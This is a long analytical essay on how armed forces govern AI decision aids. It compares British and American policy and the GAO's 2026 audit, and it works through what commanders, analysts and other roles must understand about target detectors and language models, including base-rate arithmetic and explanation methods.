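Principles like these have little effect until someone turns them into instructions. Britain did this in November 2024 with a joint service publication, JSP 936. Its first part, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones. It applies to everyone in the ministry who researches, buys, tests or uses AI. It covers software including object detection in surveillance and tools that develop courses of action, so both the launcher detector and the planning software would fall under it. Search engines and predictive text are exempt, as are common office tools when what they produce carries little risk.

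Several of its rules concern advice in particular. The directive warns that mistakes in software that only produces information can be subtle, and that a language model's believable errors may mislead people into poor decisions. It therefore sets these requirements:

- Staff must identify every digital system within its scope that contains AI.
- A document or image that AI helped to produce must carry a statement to that effect.
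- For high-risk products, the person who owns the risk should be able to get information on how the ministry developed, used and assured the AI.
- Where AI advises an operator, staff should identify other sources of information and where they came from, to show how far the AI may sway the decision.

The two labelling rules are compulsory, but the two that would help a commander most are only recommendations. A British officer reading a one-page brief on the launcher must therefore be told that AI helped write it, but she isn't guaranteed to see the detector's test record. The recommendation about other sources would be useful because, if the box, the fused track and the written summary all depend on the same drone video, a commander who doesn't know this may count one piece of evidence as three.

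The ministry has followed its own labelling rule in at least one place. In a note at the foot of the directive's foreword, it discloses that humans and AI together produced the foreword and cover page.

JSP 936 also says that confidence in a system must be in proportion to how much people rely on it, and that those who own the risk must judge whether the evidence is adequate throughout the system's life. This is more useful than a general call for understanding because an inspector can compare the evidence with the reliance. A modest test record may be enough if an analyst checks every box against a second source, but it may not be if the platform passes boxes straight to the commander.

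JSP 936 allows exceptions for AI that cannot meet some of its requirements, but staff must then assess and manage the extra risk. For older systems, staff need only comply as far as possible and treat any unmet requirements as exceptions. This flexibility is reasonable for a ministry that already runs a lot of software, but it means a system can comply with the directive without meeting all of its requirements.

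### What "appropriate" and "relevant" leave open

Almost any level of knowledge could count as an "appropriate understanding". Suppose a force buys the launcher detector and gives its analysts a one-hour briefing on what computer vision is. An official could call that appropriate, because the analysts now know that the software sometimes makes mistakes. A stricter official might want them to know the error rates, and a third might test whether they can tell which of the software's boxes are wrong. The American, British and NATO principles allow all three standards. An auditor could not report a breach, because nobody has written down what the analysts had to know.

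The word "relevant" similarly leaves room to choose which people are included. The engineers and the project manager are clearly relevant. The judge advocate who advises on the strike and the officer at a higher headquarters who reads only the summary probably are too, but a project office could leave them out and still claim to follow the principle. A force could satisfy the American clause with engineers who understand the detector and a commander who doesn't, a division of knowledge that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition rules out.

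The wording is loose for good reasons. The American principles cover both combat and non-combat uses, so the same sentence must apply to a payroll tool and a targeting platform. A mechanic who gets a warning about an engine part does not need the same knowledge as a strike commander. A detailed list would also go out of date, because one written in 2020 would not have accounted for language models. The British policy deals with this by letting the required knowledge depend on the role and the system.

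But loosely worded principles only work if someone spells out what they mean for each system. That takes a document that names the roles, states what each person must be able to do, and sets a test. The principles permit such a document but don't require one.

### Why no clause demands a fully transparent model

None of the four texts requires that anyone be able to follow a model's internal computation. Nobody can yet do that completely for a large neural network, so requiring it would ban the detectors and language models that armed forces most want. Ministries chose instead to treat opacity as one risk among others. JSP 936 gives "unpredictable and opaque behaviour" as a reason to weigh AI against older technology, and recommends that officials record why they chose AI when the risk is major or worse.

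Secrecy is another reason, since a document that fully explained how the detector identifies a launcher would tell an enemy how to build a decoy, and suppliers don't want competitors to have their designs. The Political Declaration reflects this. It only calls for a system's methods to be transparent to a country's own defence staff, rather than to the public.

Full transparency would also be the wrong target for most users, who need to know where a system fails more than how it computes. The clauses sensibly don't require it, but they are weak because they set no minimum in its place. They could have required a published error rate for each set of operating conditions, or a log of every target nomination, without requiring anyone to explain a neural network.

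### Washington's shift to speed in 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon issued an AI strategy memo that promised to make the department "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components, from front to back", as quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). It aims to give users the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. The Pentagon also considers moving too slowly a greater risk than imperfect alignment between what a system does and what people want from it.

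The Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April, without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the document, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas humans initiate them now. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but the official was describing current practice and the chapter describes a possible future. The document accepts that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't provide any, six years after the department adopted its ethical principles.

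On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It cancels National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden issued in October 2024, and its attached guidance. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in a database of AI rules, describes the older memorandum as establishing governance frameworks for responsible use. The attached framework had required agencies to train the operators of high-impact systems and to guard against over-reliance on them.

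The new memorandum requires all AI that national security agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines each term:

- Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions.
- Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
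- Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action.

The words explainability, traceability, transparency and audit do not appear anywhere in the memorandum.

These four properties are worth having. The robustness requirement goes further than the 2020 principles, which call for testing only within a system's defined uses. An enemy with plywood decoys will push a detector outside those uses, so a force that followed this definition would test against decoys before the enemy built them. Controllability could also help, because monitoring the outcomes of target nominations would give analysts and auditors feedback from the field.

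But reliability and robustness describe how the machine performs, not whether a person understands it. The detector in the earlier example may perform exactly as its makers specified, and an analyst may still not realise that only one box in six holds a launcher. Steerability does little to help her either, because a language model that follows its instructions perfectly can still write a confident summary of a doubtful detection if nobody told it to report the doubt.

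Some of the memorandum's other orders may partly make up for this. Officials had 120 days to develop a curriculum that trains "relevant personnel" to use AI and teaches them the capabilities and limitations of the current AI frontier. People with this general knowledge may still not know where a particular detector fails, but a good course could teach them to ask. Agencies must also make sure that no company can materially change a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If they enforce this, officials will know when a supplier makes such a change. The memorandum also ordered standard test methods, a governance policy with reporting requirements and a classified annex. Any of these could reintroduce traceability, but agencies may keep some of the results secret.

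The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) promotes the memorandum as a way to get the best systems to troops while preserving clear lines of accountability. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. The memorandum does keep commanders accountable, since it makes them responsible for lawful use at every level. But a commander can be accountable for a strike without understanding the software behind it, so this doesn't resolve the concern about opaque advice.

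The 2020 principles remain Pentagon policy. The memorandum doesn't mention them, and in October Congress's auditors still listed them among the department's adopted policies. However, the president has ordered the Pentagon to bring all its relevant policies into line with the memorandum and review them every year. Officials who want to keep the "Traceable" principle will have to defend it without support from the memorandum.

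The Pentagon has shown that it can write a precise traceability rule for AI. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, for programmers who use AI to write code. Software teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software, so that others can assess the risk and trace the parts that came from AI. The AI services they use must let designated authorities audit and monitor that use. People must also review and approve any AI-generated change to code that is critical for safety or security. The instruction does not cover advice to commanders, but much of it would carry over. It would be no harder to write a rule that every target nomination must record the model, its version and the person who accepted it.

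### The autonomous weapons directive

NSPM-11 also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, which was last updated in January 2023. According to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, the directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, sets testing requirements, and requires that humans can intervene if a weapon behaves in unintended ways. It also calls for controls that trained operators can readily understand. A platform that only advises is mostly outside its scope, but the directive is a useful model because, unlike the 2020 principles, it assigns named senior officials to review particular systems before the Pentagon develops or fields them.

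The 90 days ended on 3 September. Officials were still revising the directive later that month, according to a Washington Post report summarized by the Romanian newspaper Adevărul in *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, so it is unclear whether the directive will keep its requirement for understandable controls.

Outsiders also know little about how well the existing version works. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive or which weapons it has reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Even a strict and well-run review gives the public little assurance if nobody outside can confirm that it took place.

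### What countries have agreed with each other

Governments have made less progress together than separately. The third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Of the 85 countries that attended, 35 endorsed its declaration, a non-binding list of principles that includes human responsibility, testing, and training for the people who operate military AI. The United States and China did not sign. The United States had launched the 2023 declaration with similar content, so its decision not to sign this one reflects its current policy more than any flaw in the wording.

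Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In early September 2026, hundreds of diplomats met in Geneva to work on a draft of possible rules. According to Adevărul, the American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours on the last day getting provisions removed. These provisions would have required weapons to work predictably and reliably, called on countries to consider ethics, and required a person to verify AI-identified military targets before an attack. The session was closed to cameras and civil society groups. The two delegations each brought about ten lawyers, roughly double the number in many others, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

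The deletion of human verification matters most for advisory systems, because the requirement covered targets that AI had identified. But the text was only a draft, and existing law still obliges attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, so UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, a Ukrainian news agency's summary, goes too far in suggesting that the rules have become looser. The draft would have added that a person must carry out the check. Without that requirement, a country could argue that it had verified a target by having a second algorithm check the first one's output.

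The American position is also hard to reconcile with the country's domestic policy. In June the president ordered that all national security AI be reliable, and in September his delegation had the word "reliably" removed from an international draft. The United States may accept the standard but not want other countries to hold it to that standard. Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, another Ukrainian account of the Post's story, reports that Trump, in his speech to the UN General Assembly, rejected what he called a "globalist" scheme to control AI, which would fit this explanation.

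Delegations are due to return to Geneva in November 2026 for the convention's review conference. Glavcom reports that the talks so far are advisory, and that countries will decide at the conference whether to move to a formal negotiating mandate or a treaty. Even a treaty would mainly govern autonomous weapons, so the duty to understand software that only gives advice would still come from national policy and the general law of war.

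### The Pentagon's record

On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for the US Congress, published a review of how well the Pentagon follows its own guidance. GAO measured the Pentagon mainly against a 2021 memo and a 2022 plan. The memo sets out six "tenets" for putting the ethical principles into practice: governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition life cycle, validation of requirements, a responsible AI ecosystem and the AI workforce. The plan divides the work into 64 efforts.

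As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 efforts were incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The Pentagon had finished the other 35, a little over half, in about four years. The count doesn't show whether the unfinished efforts are minor paperwork or the most important part of the plan.

The Responsible AI Division, which is supposed to help the rest of the department apply the guidance, had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while their office was being restructured. The restructuring began in August 2025, when the deputy secretary moved the division's parent, the Chief Digital and AI Office, under the department's research and engineering chief. His memo, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s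 Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), presents the move as a way to drive AI adoption.

The division also runs a working council where different parts of the Pentagon compare experience. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because the division's staff were busy with other tasks, including guidance on generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that working together could have eased problems they had during the gap. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* adds that the council exists partly to resolve differing interpretations of the guidance. Offices were bound to differ over what words like "appropriate" in the principles mean, and for most of a year they had no regular place to resolve those differences.

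GAO also ran a survey, which news outlets describe differently. KJZZ, an Arizona public radio station, says it covered ten officials who were building ten weapons and tools. Military Times says it covered ten components, the Pentagon's term for its main organisations, and ExecutiveGov says ten components reported on ten selected use cases. These accounts are consistent if one official from each component answered for one project. The projects included tools that identify targets, process surveillance data and improve tactical decisions, so several were similar to the systems discussed here.

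Most respondents had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Six of the ten had identified risks in using their project in operations, which is a good sign if it means that somebody looked. Two other answers are more worrying:

- Four officials said that the requirements for their project were not aligned with the tenets.
- Three said they did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after its release.

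Requirements are the written list of what a system must do, and an auditor can only check the system against that list. If the requirements don't say that the launcher detector must log its version and threshold, the supplier can leave the log out without breaking any promise, and adding it later will probably cost more. The answers on monitoring matter because an enemy's new tactics can make good test results obsolete within weeks. An answer of "don't know" doesn't necessarily mean "no", and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that some of the projects were at an early stage.

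The survey is too small to give a rate for the whole department. It covered ten selected projects out of the more than 300 AI projects under way at the Pentagon, and those ten may be better or worse than the others. Officials were also describing their own projects, so they had some reason to be generous. But the survey does show that teams can develop tools of this kind without building the tenets into their requirements.

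This is possible partly because the tenets are not orders. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," Czyz told KJZZ, "so it's not a department instruction." Programmers who use AI to write code have had an instruction since September, but teams that build targeting software have the five principles and a memo that the department has signalled they should follow.

GAO recommended that the division's parent office give the council a formal charter that sets out its duties and meeting schedule, and deal with the staffing shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both, but its record on earlier advice is a reason for caution. GAO reported in 2022 that the department was still working on guidance to define who does what in AI. In a later review, GAO asked the department to update its AI workforce plans, but by September 2025 it had received no new information on that work. GAO has now asked Congress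 to consider ordering the Pentagon to act on two older recommendations, on dividing responsibilities and on identifying the AI workforce. At a hearing in May 2025, Republican congressman Don Bacon said the department had no shortage of senior officials but "too little clarity in who is responsible for what", according to Military Times.

### Britain's record

The British directive, JSP 936, is stricter than the American memo, but the ministry admits it cannot yet fully comply. The cover note calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the tools and frameworks that staff need are still in development. A team that falls short should understand the risk and plan how to comply. The ministry also refuses to publish a list of compliant systems because, it says, compliance depends on how a team builds and uses a system, not on what the system does.

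That reasoning is sound up to a point, because the same detector could be acceptable in a unit that checks the detector's output and unacceptable in one that doesn't. But the ministry could still publish how many of its projects have completed an ethical risk assessment, or how many have asked for exceptions. Without such figures, an outsider can compare British and American rules but not how well people follow them.

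The directive does at least make particular people responsible. Each major part of the ministry has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who advises on how to apply the rules and works with a nominated person to make sure staff have suitable training. The ministry has also given its teams a template for model cards, short documents that describe a model's purpose, data and limits. It has promised to review the directive at least every two years, so the first review is due by November 2026. That review would be a good time to make the recommendation about test information for commanders a requirement.

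### Does care slow armed forces down?

The Pentagon has a serious argument for speed. NSPM-11 claims that earlier administrations held back AI with "undue bureaucracy" while competitors fielded their own systems with little human oversight. If an opponent's software finds launchers in minutes and an American unit needs hours, people will die because of the delay, possibly including civilians in the town a launcher fires on. Slow review may also achieve little. If approval takes a year and suppliers replace their models every few months, each model will have been replaced by the time it is approved.

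GAO says that responsible practices make adoption faster. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI, because good testing shows whether a system works and teaches operators its strengths and limits. The review offers some support for this, since six of the ten components said that sharing resources and good practice would help them apply the tenets. But not every safeguard can speed up adoption. Testing a detector against new decoys and training analysts to spot its mistakes both take time, so a unit that skips them will have its software sooner.

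The argument for speed gives the Pentagon a reason to keep its tests short and to run them alongside development. It doesn't explain why seven posts stayed empty or why the council has no charter, because filling a post or scheduling a meeting need not delay any project.

The 30-day target for new models puts speed in real conflict with understanding, since every change of model requires new tests and retraining. An armed force could safely meet the target for drafting routine documents, where mistakes are usually easy to correct. For target nominations, it would have to show that a month is long enough for the tests and training, or keep the older model until both are finished.

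## What does each person need to know?

Whether a month is long enough to prepare people for a new model depends on what they have to learn, which differs between a commander and an engineer. The official principles don't specify what each person needs to know. A force can work this out for a particular system by asking what decisions each person makes and what mistakes they could make through ignorance.

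### Three kinds of knowledge

Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, starts from two properties that people want from military AI. It should be predictable, meaning that it does what people expect, and understandable, meaning that it does so for reasons they can make sense of. He also asks how much of each a given use requires. For people who receive advice, it helps to divide the second property again, because "how does this work?" and "why this output?" are different questions. That makes three kinds of knowledge:

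- Knowing how the model computes covers its design, its training and what its weights do.
- Knowing when it works covers its operating envelope and its error rates in different conditions.
- Knowing why it gave this output covers what in this particular frame raised the score.

People can have any one of these without the others. In JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence accepts that designers may know in depth how a network learns yet be unable to explain one of its decisions in human terms. The ministry concludes that performance is what matters, so it treats testing as critical.

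Test results have limits too. A follow-up study on data problems, which UNIDIR (2021) summarises, warns that some failures of autonomous systems are inevitable and impossible to anticipate. Anyone who needs to know when a system works therefore also needs to know that the list of its failures is incomplete.

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 professionals who had built or used AI or autonomous systems, including former military personnel and government scientists. Only three said outright that they wanted explanations of how the AI works. More than half wanted to know about its data or see how it behaved in more situations. When they asked for explanations, they asked more about the system's general behaviour than about single decisions, although most explanation tools address single decisions. But 11 of the 18 thought that they or others sometimes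 need to examine the technical details. The sample was small, and everyone in it had a postgraduate degree. What people want may also differ from what improves their decisions.

### Seven roles

The table applies these distinctions to the launcher detector. The operator runs the system and the analyst interprets its output, though one sergeant may do both jobs.

| Role | Decides | Needs to know | Can do without |
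|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which data, model and alert threshold to use | How the model computes, what the training images leave out, how users will handle an alert | Plans for particular strikes |
| Tester | Whether the detector meets its requirements, and where | The intended use, what counts as an error, how an enemy might hide or imitate a launcher | The design history, unless a failure needs diagnosis |
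| Procurement officer | What to buy and on what terms | What evidence would support the supplier's claims, what access and updates the contract must secure | How to train a model |
| Legal adviser | What to advise about a system or an attack | What the output measures, what it ignores, the conditions attached to its approval | The weights |
| Intelligence analyst | Whether to accept, reject or investigate an output | Where the detector goes wrong, how launcher crews behave, how common launchers are in the area | The mathematics of training |
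| Operator | Whether to use the system here and now | The edge of the envelope, signs of malfunction, the current version, how to work without it | The mathematics of training |
| Commander | Whether to rely on the system, and whether to strike | How likely this nomination is to be wrong, and what independent evidence supports it | The design, and the arithmetic if the staff can do it |

Developers need the most detailed knowledge of how the model computes, because they have to repair it, but they can't rely on that knowledge alone. In ordinary software, an engineer can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and back again. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that machine learning often breaks this link at the lowest level, so nobody can point to the weights that carry out "detect launchers under netting". Developers must instead show that the training method and the data together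 meet the intent of the requirement. The ministry also requires them to find out what users need and to involve users in testing, including after retraining. Users' needs can change the design. For example, a lower alert threshold finds more launchers but adds false alerts, which is a bad trade if analysts have ten seconds for each box.

A tester needs to know what counts as an error more than how the algorithm works. If the detector draws a box around a fuel trailer parked against a launcher, one tester might record a hit and another a miss, which would change the error rate that everyone else relies on. The system evaluators Hoffman and colleagues interviewed wanted exact definitions of the measures, and not all of them needed to understand the algorithms. JSP 936 provides for a separate team to verify the model on data kept apart from the training data, including cases at and beyond the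 edge of the envelope. The team needs to know the terrain and the enemy's tricks to choose those cases well.

A procurement officer needs to know what to ask for before signing a contract. A supplier's claim of "90 per cent" means little until the officer learns which vehicles, sensors and weather it covers, and how many false alerts the system gave. One of Hoffman and colleagues' interviewees complained, "Contractors promise us the world." British teams must make suppliers demonstrate their competence, and should consider including access to data, algorithms and models in contracts. Without that access, testers may struggle to check a later update.

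The US Department of Defense's *DoD AI Education Strategy* (2020) placed buyers among the first to be trained, with a first pilot for 84 acquisition and requirements staff. It delayed training for most end users until their systems arrived, so that they could learn the strengths and limits of the software they were about to use. This order is sensible if the training is repeated whenever the software changes substantially.

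A legal adviser's needs depend on whether they are reviewing a system or advising on a strike. *AI, the Box, and the Black*, an article from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war centre, describes the traditional view that armed forces should not acquire unlawful weapons, so commanders can have confidence in whatever they receive. It then considers what happens if a reviewer decides that an AI system deserves less than full trust. One workable answer is to approve the system with conditions, such as use only in daylight and with a second sensor. The adviser at headquarters then needs to know those conditions and whether the planned strike meets them.

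During a strike, the adviser also has to assess each part of an output separately. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, which introduces a later report by Holland Michel, gives the example of software that reports 85 per cent confidence that a vehicle is an enemy tank that poses a threat, and recommends long-range artillery. This output combines a classification, a judgement about danger and a proposed attack. Tests of vehicle recognition might support the classification, but they can't show that the tank is a threat or that shelling it is lawful. Legal professionals in the Hoffman interviews wanted to "look under the hood", but they worked in areas such as contracts and litigation, where there is usually time to call in an engineer.

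Reasons for single outputs are most useful to an intelligence analyst, because she has to decide whether to believe a particular box. CREST's *Understanding the problem of explanation when using AI in intelligence analysis* breaks an explanation into a cluster of features that typically occur together, a belief about why they do, and a policy that justifies the belief and connects it to action. For the launcher, the cluster might be a long tube, netting and fresh tyre tracks, and the belief might be that crews hide their vehicles soon after moving. Software that highlights the tube and the tracks supplies only the cluster. To judge what those features mean, the analyst has to know how launcher crews behave, which a course on AI won't teach her.

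Analysts also have to explain outputs to other people. One of Hoffman and colleagues' interviewees, who had worked on predictive models for intelligence, disliked having to tell a commander, "I do not really know how this answer came out". The interviewee varied the inputs one at a time to see which ones changed the answer, and sometimes compared the result with a separate manual analysis.

Most service members will use AI systems. NDU Press (2023), the publisher at the US National Defense University, expects far fewer to maintain them and very few to design them. According to the longer text of Britain's "Understanding" principle, reproduced in *What does Understanding mean in the context of AI development*, the necessary knowledge may include when not to use the system. Operators need this knowledge most. JSP 936 requires staff to tell them the system's operating context and to monitor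 whether conditions stay within it. It also calls for training on cases hard enough to make a team fall back on other ways of working. An operator who has never practised without an AI-based detector may be slow to switch it off in a sandstorm. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* argues that learning to assess situations quickly with a machine would not be very disruptive, because armed forces already train people to make quick assessments.

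Commanders have to combine a lot of information quickly, and *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) urges them to balance their enthusiasm for these systems with an understanding of the limits. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes a standard of "functional confidence", which means enough confidence to delegate a task to a machine within defined bounds. *How much understanding is sufficient?*, a discussion card produced with the British defence laboratory Dstl, says that operators need practical knowledge of limits and failures, while decision-makers need a broader view of capabilities, strategic risks, governance and ethics. That broader view suits a general deciding whether to adopt a system, but a commander about to approve a strike also needs to know how likely the target nomination is to be wrong.

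The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledged in its directive JSP 936 that it had no set competency profiles for any AI-specific role. The directive requires staff to be trained and supervised until they are competent, and outside experts to help where the ministry lacks the skills. Without competency profiles, however, it is hard to say when supervision can end.

### Reading one alert

Suppose a detector finds 90 per cent of missile launchers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other vehicles. A unit first uses it on 1,000 vehicles in open country, including 20 launchers, and then on 1,000 vehicles around a missile base, including 200 launchers.

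| | Open country | Missile base |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 20 | 200 |
| True alerts | 18 | 180 |
| False alerts | 49 | 40 |
| Share of alerts that are right | About 27% | About 82% |
| Launchers among vehicles without an alert | 2 of 933 | 20 of 780 |

In open country, 18 of the 20 launchers (90 per cent) trigger alerts, and so do 49 of the other 980 vehicles (5 per cent). So 18 of the 67 alerts are right. In general, if *b* is the share of vehicles that are launchers, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alert rate, the chance that an alert is right is *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

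Odds make this easier to use in the field. A launcher is 18 times as likely as another vehicle to set off the detector (90 divided by 5), so each alert multiplies the odds by 18. In open country, the odds that a vehicle is a launcher start at 1 to 49, and an alert raises them to 18 to 49. With this detector, an alert is more likely to be right than wrong only where more than one vehicle in 19 is a launcher.

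To read an alert correctly, the operator therefore needs both error rates for the current conditions and a rough idea of how common launchers are nearby. The estimate of how common they are comes from intelligence about the enemy and may be vague. If the staff can say only that 10 to 40 of the 1,000 vehicles are launchers, the chance that an alert is right is between about 15 and 43 per cent. Even the top of that range is below half, which is a good reason to look again before reporting a launcher. A unit that has recently checked 40 alerts in the same area and found 11 launchers can use that result instead of the formula.

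The operator should also know what it means when no box appears. Around the base, one in 39 unmarked vehicles is a launcher, compared with about one in 470 in open country. So an alert is more trustworthy at the base than in open country, but the absence of an alert is less trustworthy there.

The commander needs to know the chance that the alert is right, the number of launchers assumed in calculating that chance, and how much the other evidence adds. Suppose a radar with the same error rates, whose mistakes are independent of the detector's, also indicates a launcher. In open country, the odds rise by another factor of 18, to 324 to 49, which is a probability of about 87 per cent. If the second source is instead a written summary of the same drone video, the odds don't rise.

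Inspecting the model's weights would not help with any of this. The weights are the same in both places, yet an alert is right 27 per cent of the time in one and 82 per cent in the other. The number of launchers nearby depends on the enemy, so it isn't in the weights, and even the error rates come from testing. An explanation of the particular output might help more, since an analyst who sees that the detector reacted to a drainpipe can discard the alert. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how often such explanations improve decisions.

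A confidence score on the screen can also mislead. A score of 0.9 might match how often the system was right in a test where half the vehicles were launchers, but be far too high in open country, where launchers are rarer.

### What a language model changes

Users can't make the same calculation for a language model, because it has no single error rate. A model might copy map coordinates out of reports almost perfectly and often be wrong about what the enemy intends. Testers can check the coordinates against the reports, but they may never learn the enemy's intentions. Users therefore have to know whether anyone has tested the model on the kind of task at hand. The ICRC, drawing on Holland Michel's later report, observes that a system's limits become harder to judge as people use it for a wider variety of tasks that are difficult to define mathematically.

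A language model's answers also depend on how a question is worded. An officer who asks "What shows that this vehicle is a launcher?" may get a list of supporting evidence even if the vehicle is a fuel truck. Users need to learn to ask neutral questions, rephrase them and check the answers against the original reports. An officer has reason to doubt an answer that changes with the wording, but a consistent answer can still be wrong because the model can repeat the same mistake.

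Updates can make a user's experience out of date even when average performance doesn't change. Suppose the old model gets 10 of 100 test questions wrong, and the new one gets 10 different questions wrong. An analyst who learned the old model's weak spots will now look for errors in the wrong places. The UK Ministry of Defence requires tests of existing behaviour as well as new behaviour after an update, because retraining can make a model lose abilities. Users don't need the full test results, but they need to know which version they have, what it now does worse and which of their old habits no longer work.

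Another of the British cards, *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, summarises a related argument that Heather Roff and David Danks made in 2018 about weapons that adapt. They thought consistent behaviour was a good enough basis for trusting simple tools, but that trusting adaptive systems required a deeper understanding of their dispositions. Military purchasing and training, they argued, did little to provide that understanding. A language model that its supplier keeps replacing raises much the same problem, even if it never learns in the field.

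### Testing a person's understanding

If understanding a system means being able to predict when it will be right or wrong, the most direct way to test someone's understanding is to ask them for predictions. A certificate of attendance doesn't show that they understand the system, and neither does their own confidence.

An examiner could choose 100 frames that a trainee has never seen, taken from the conditions the unit expects, and run the detector on them beforehand. The trainee then predicts whether the detector will get each frame right. Suppose it gets ten wrong. A trainee who answers "right" every time scores 90 without showing any understanding. Another trainee marks 20 frames as likely failures and catches eight of the ten mistakes. She scores only 86, because she missed two mistakes and doubted 12 frames that the detector got right. The examiner should therefore count the failures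 each trainee spots separately from the correct results they doubt.

Each role needs its own test questions. An examiner could tell an operator that the unit is moving from the missile base to open country, and ask how many of the next 20 alerts are likely to be right. The correct answer is five or six, down from about 16 at the base. The examiner could also test whether a commander notices that all three "sources" in a brief come from the same drone, and whether a legal adviser notices that a night-time target nomination came from a system that reviewers approved only for daylight.

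*AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) describes a course that teaches US enlisted personnel to recognise when an AI system fails. It includes a task in which they apply what they have learned to a Navy setting, which is a better test than asking for definitions. But the designers left out their modules on language technologies and decision support, which they considered less relevant to training on robotics, so the results provide little evidence of how trainees would handle advice from an AI system.

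The US Air Force now wants its AI specialists to prove their skills, whereas completing a course used to be enough, according to Military Times' *Air Force releases plan to recruit, retain AI professionals* (2026). It wants everyone else to have basic AI literacy. Many of the people who read alerts and approve strikes are likely to be in this larger group.

Prediction tests could also show whether experience helps. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* suggests that experts may develop an intuitive understanding of an opaque system's performance, and that explanation tools are only part of getting to know it. If analysts who have used a detector for a year predict its failures no better than newcomers do, their intuition about it is of little use.

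Such tests can't include failures nobody has thought of, but an examiner can add frames far outside the envelope and see whether the trainee admits she doesn't know. A good score also doesn't guarantee that she will question the machine at four in the morning, when a launcher appears to be about to fire.

A person's score should apply only to the software version they were tested on. When a supplier replaces the model, the unit can repeat the test to measure how many days its analysts must practice before they can predict the new model's failures as well as they predicted the old one's.

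## Do explanations help people judge the system's advice?

Researchers have built many tools that explain a model's outputs and have tested them on thousands of people. They commonly find that explanations make people more willing to accept advice without making them better at noticing when it is wrong. So explanations may not help an analyst catch a new model's mistakes before learning where it fails. They seem more useful when a person can quickly check them against something else.

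### Five ways to explain one alert

Suppose the launcher detector flags a vehicle under netting in open country. It is a flatbed lorry carrying a length of drainpipe, but the analyst doesn't know that.

A heat map colours the parts of the image that raised the detector's score. One way to make it is to cover a patch, run the detector again and record how far the score falls. Suppose the score is 0.90 for the whole image, 0.20 with the tube covered, 0.50 with the netting covered and 0.10 with both covered. Covering only the tube lowers the score by 0.70, and covering only the netting lowers it by 0.40. These drops add up to 1.10, more than the 0.80 drop from covering both, because part of the score depends on both being visible.

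SHAP, a method based on game theory, deals with this by averaging each feature's contribution over the orders in which the features could be added. The tube adds 0.40 if it comes first and 0.70 if it comes after the netting, so its share is 0.55. The netting's share is 0.25, for a total of 0.80. Dividing a score among its inputs like this is called feature attribution. It also works on tables of data, such as a vehicle's speed and radar signature.

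The system's explanation highlights the tube on the analyst's screen whether it is a launch tube or a drainpipe. If the explanation had highlighted a nearby shed instead, she could have discarded the alert. With the tube highlighted, she still has to decide which it is.

The software can also show similar past cases. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the software finds the labelled training images with the closest lists. If two of the five nearest images show lorries with pipes, the analyst has good reason to look again. But if the training set contained no such lorries, all five may show launchers, which would make the mistake look well supported.

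Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides from DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, describes a test of this method on radiologists. The software chose the example scans that would best teach a user why it had or had not diagnosed a collapsed lung. The radiologists were then better at predicting the software's answer than at predicting the condition. They had learned about the software, but predicting its answer is not enough to diagnose a patient correctly.

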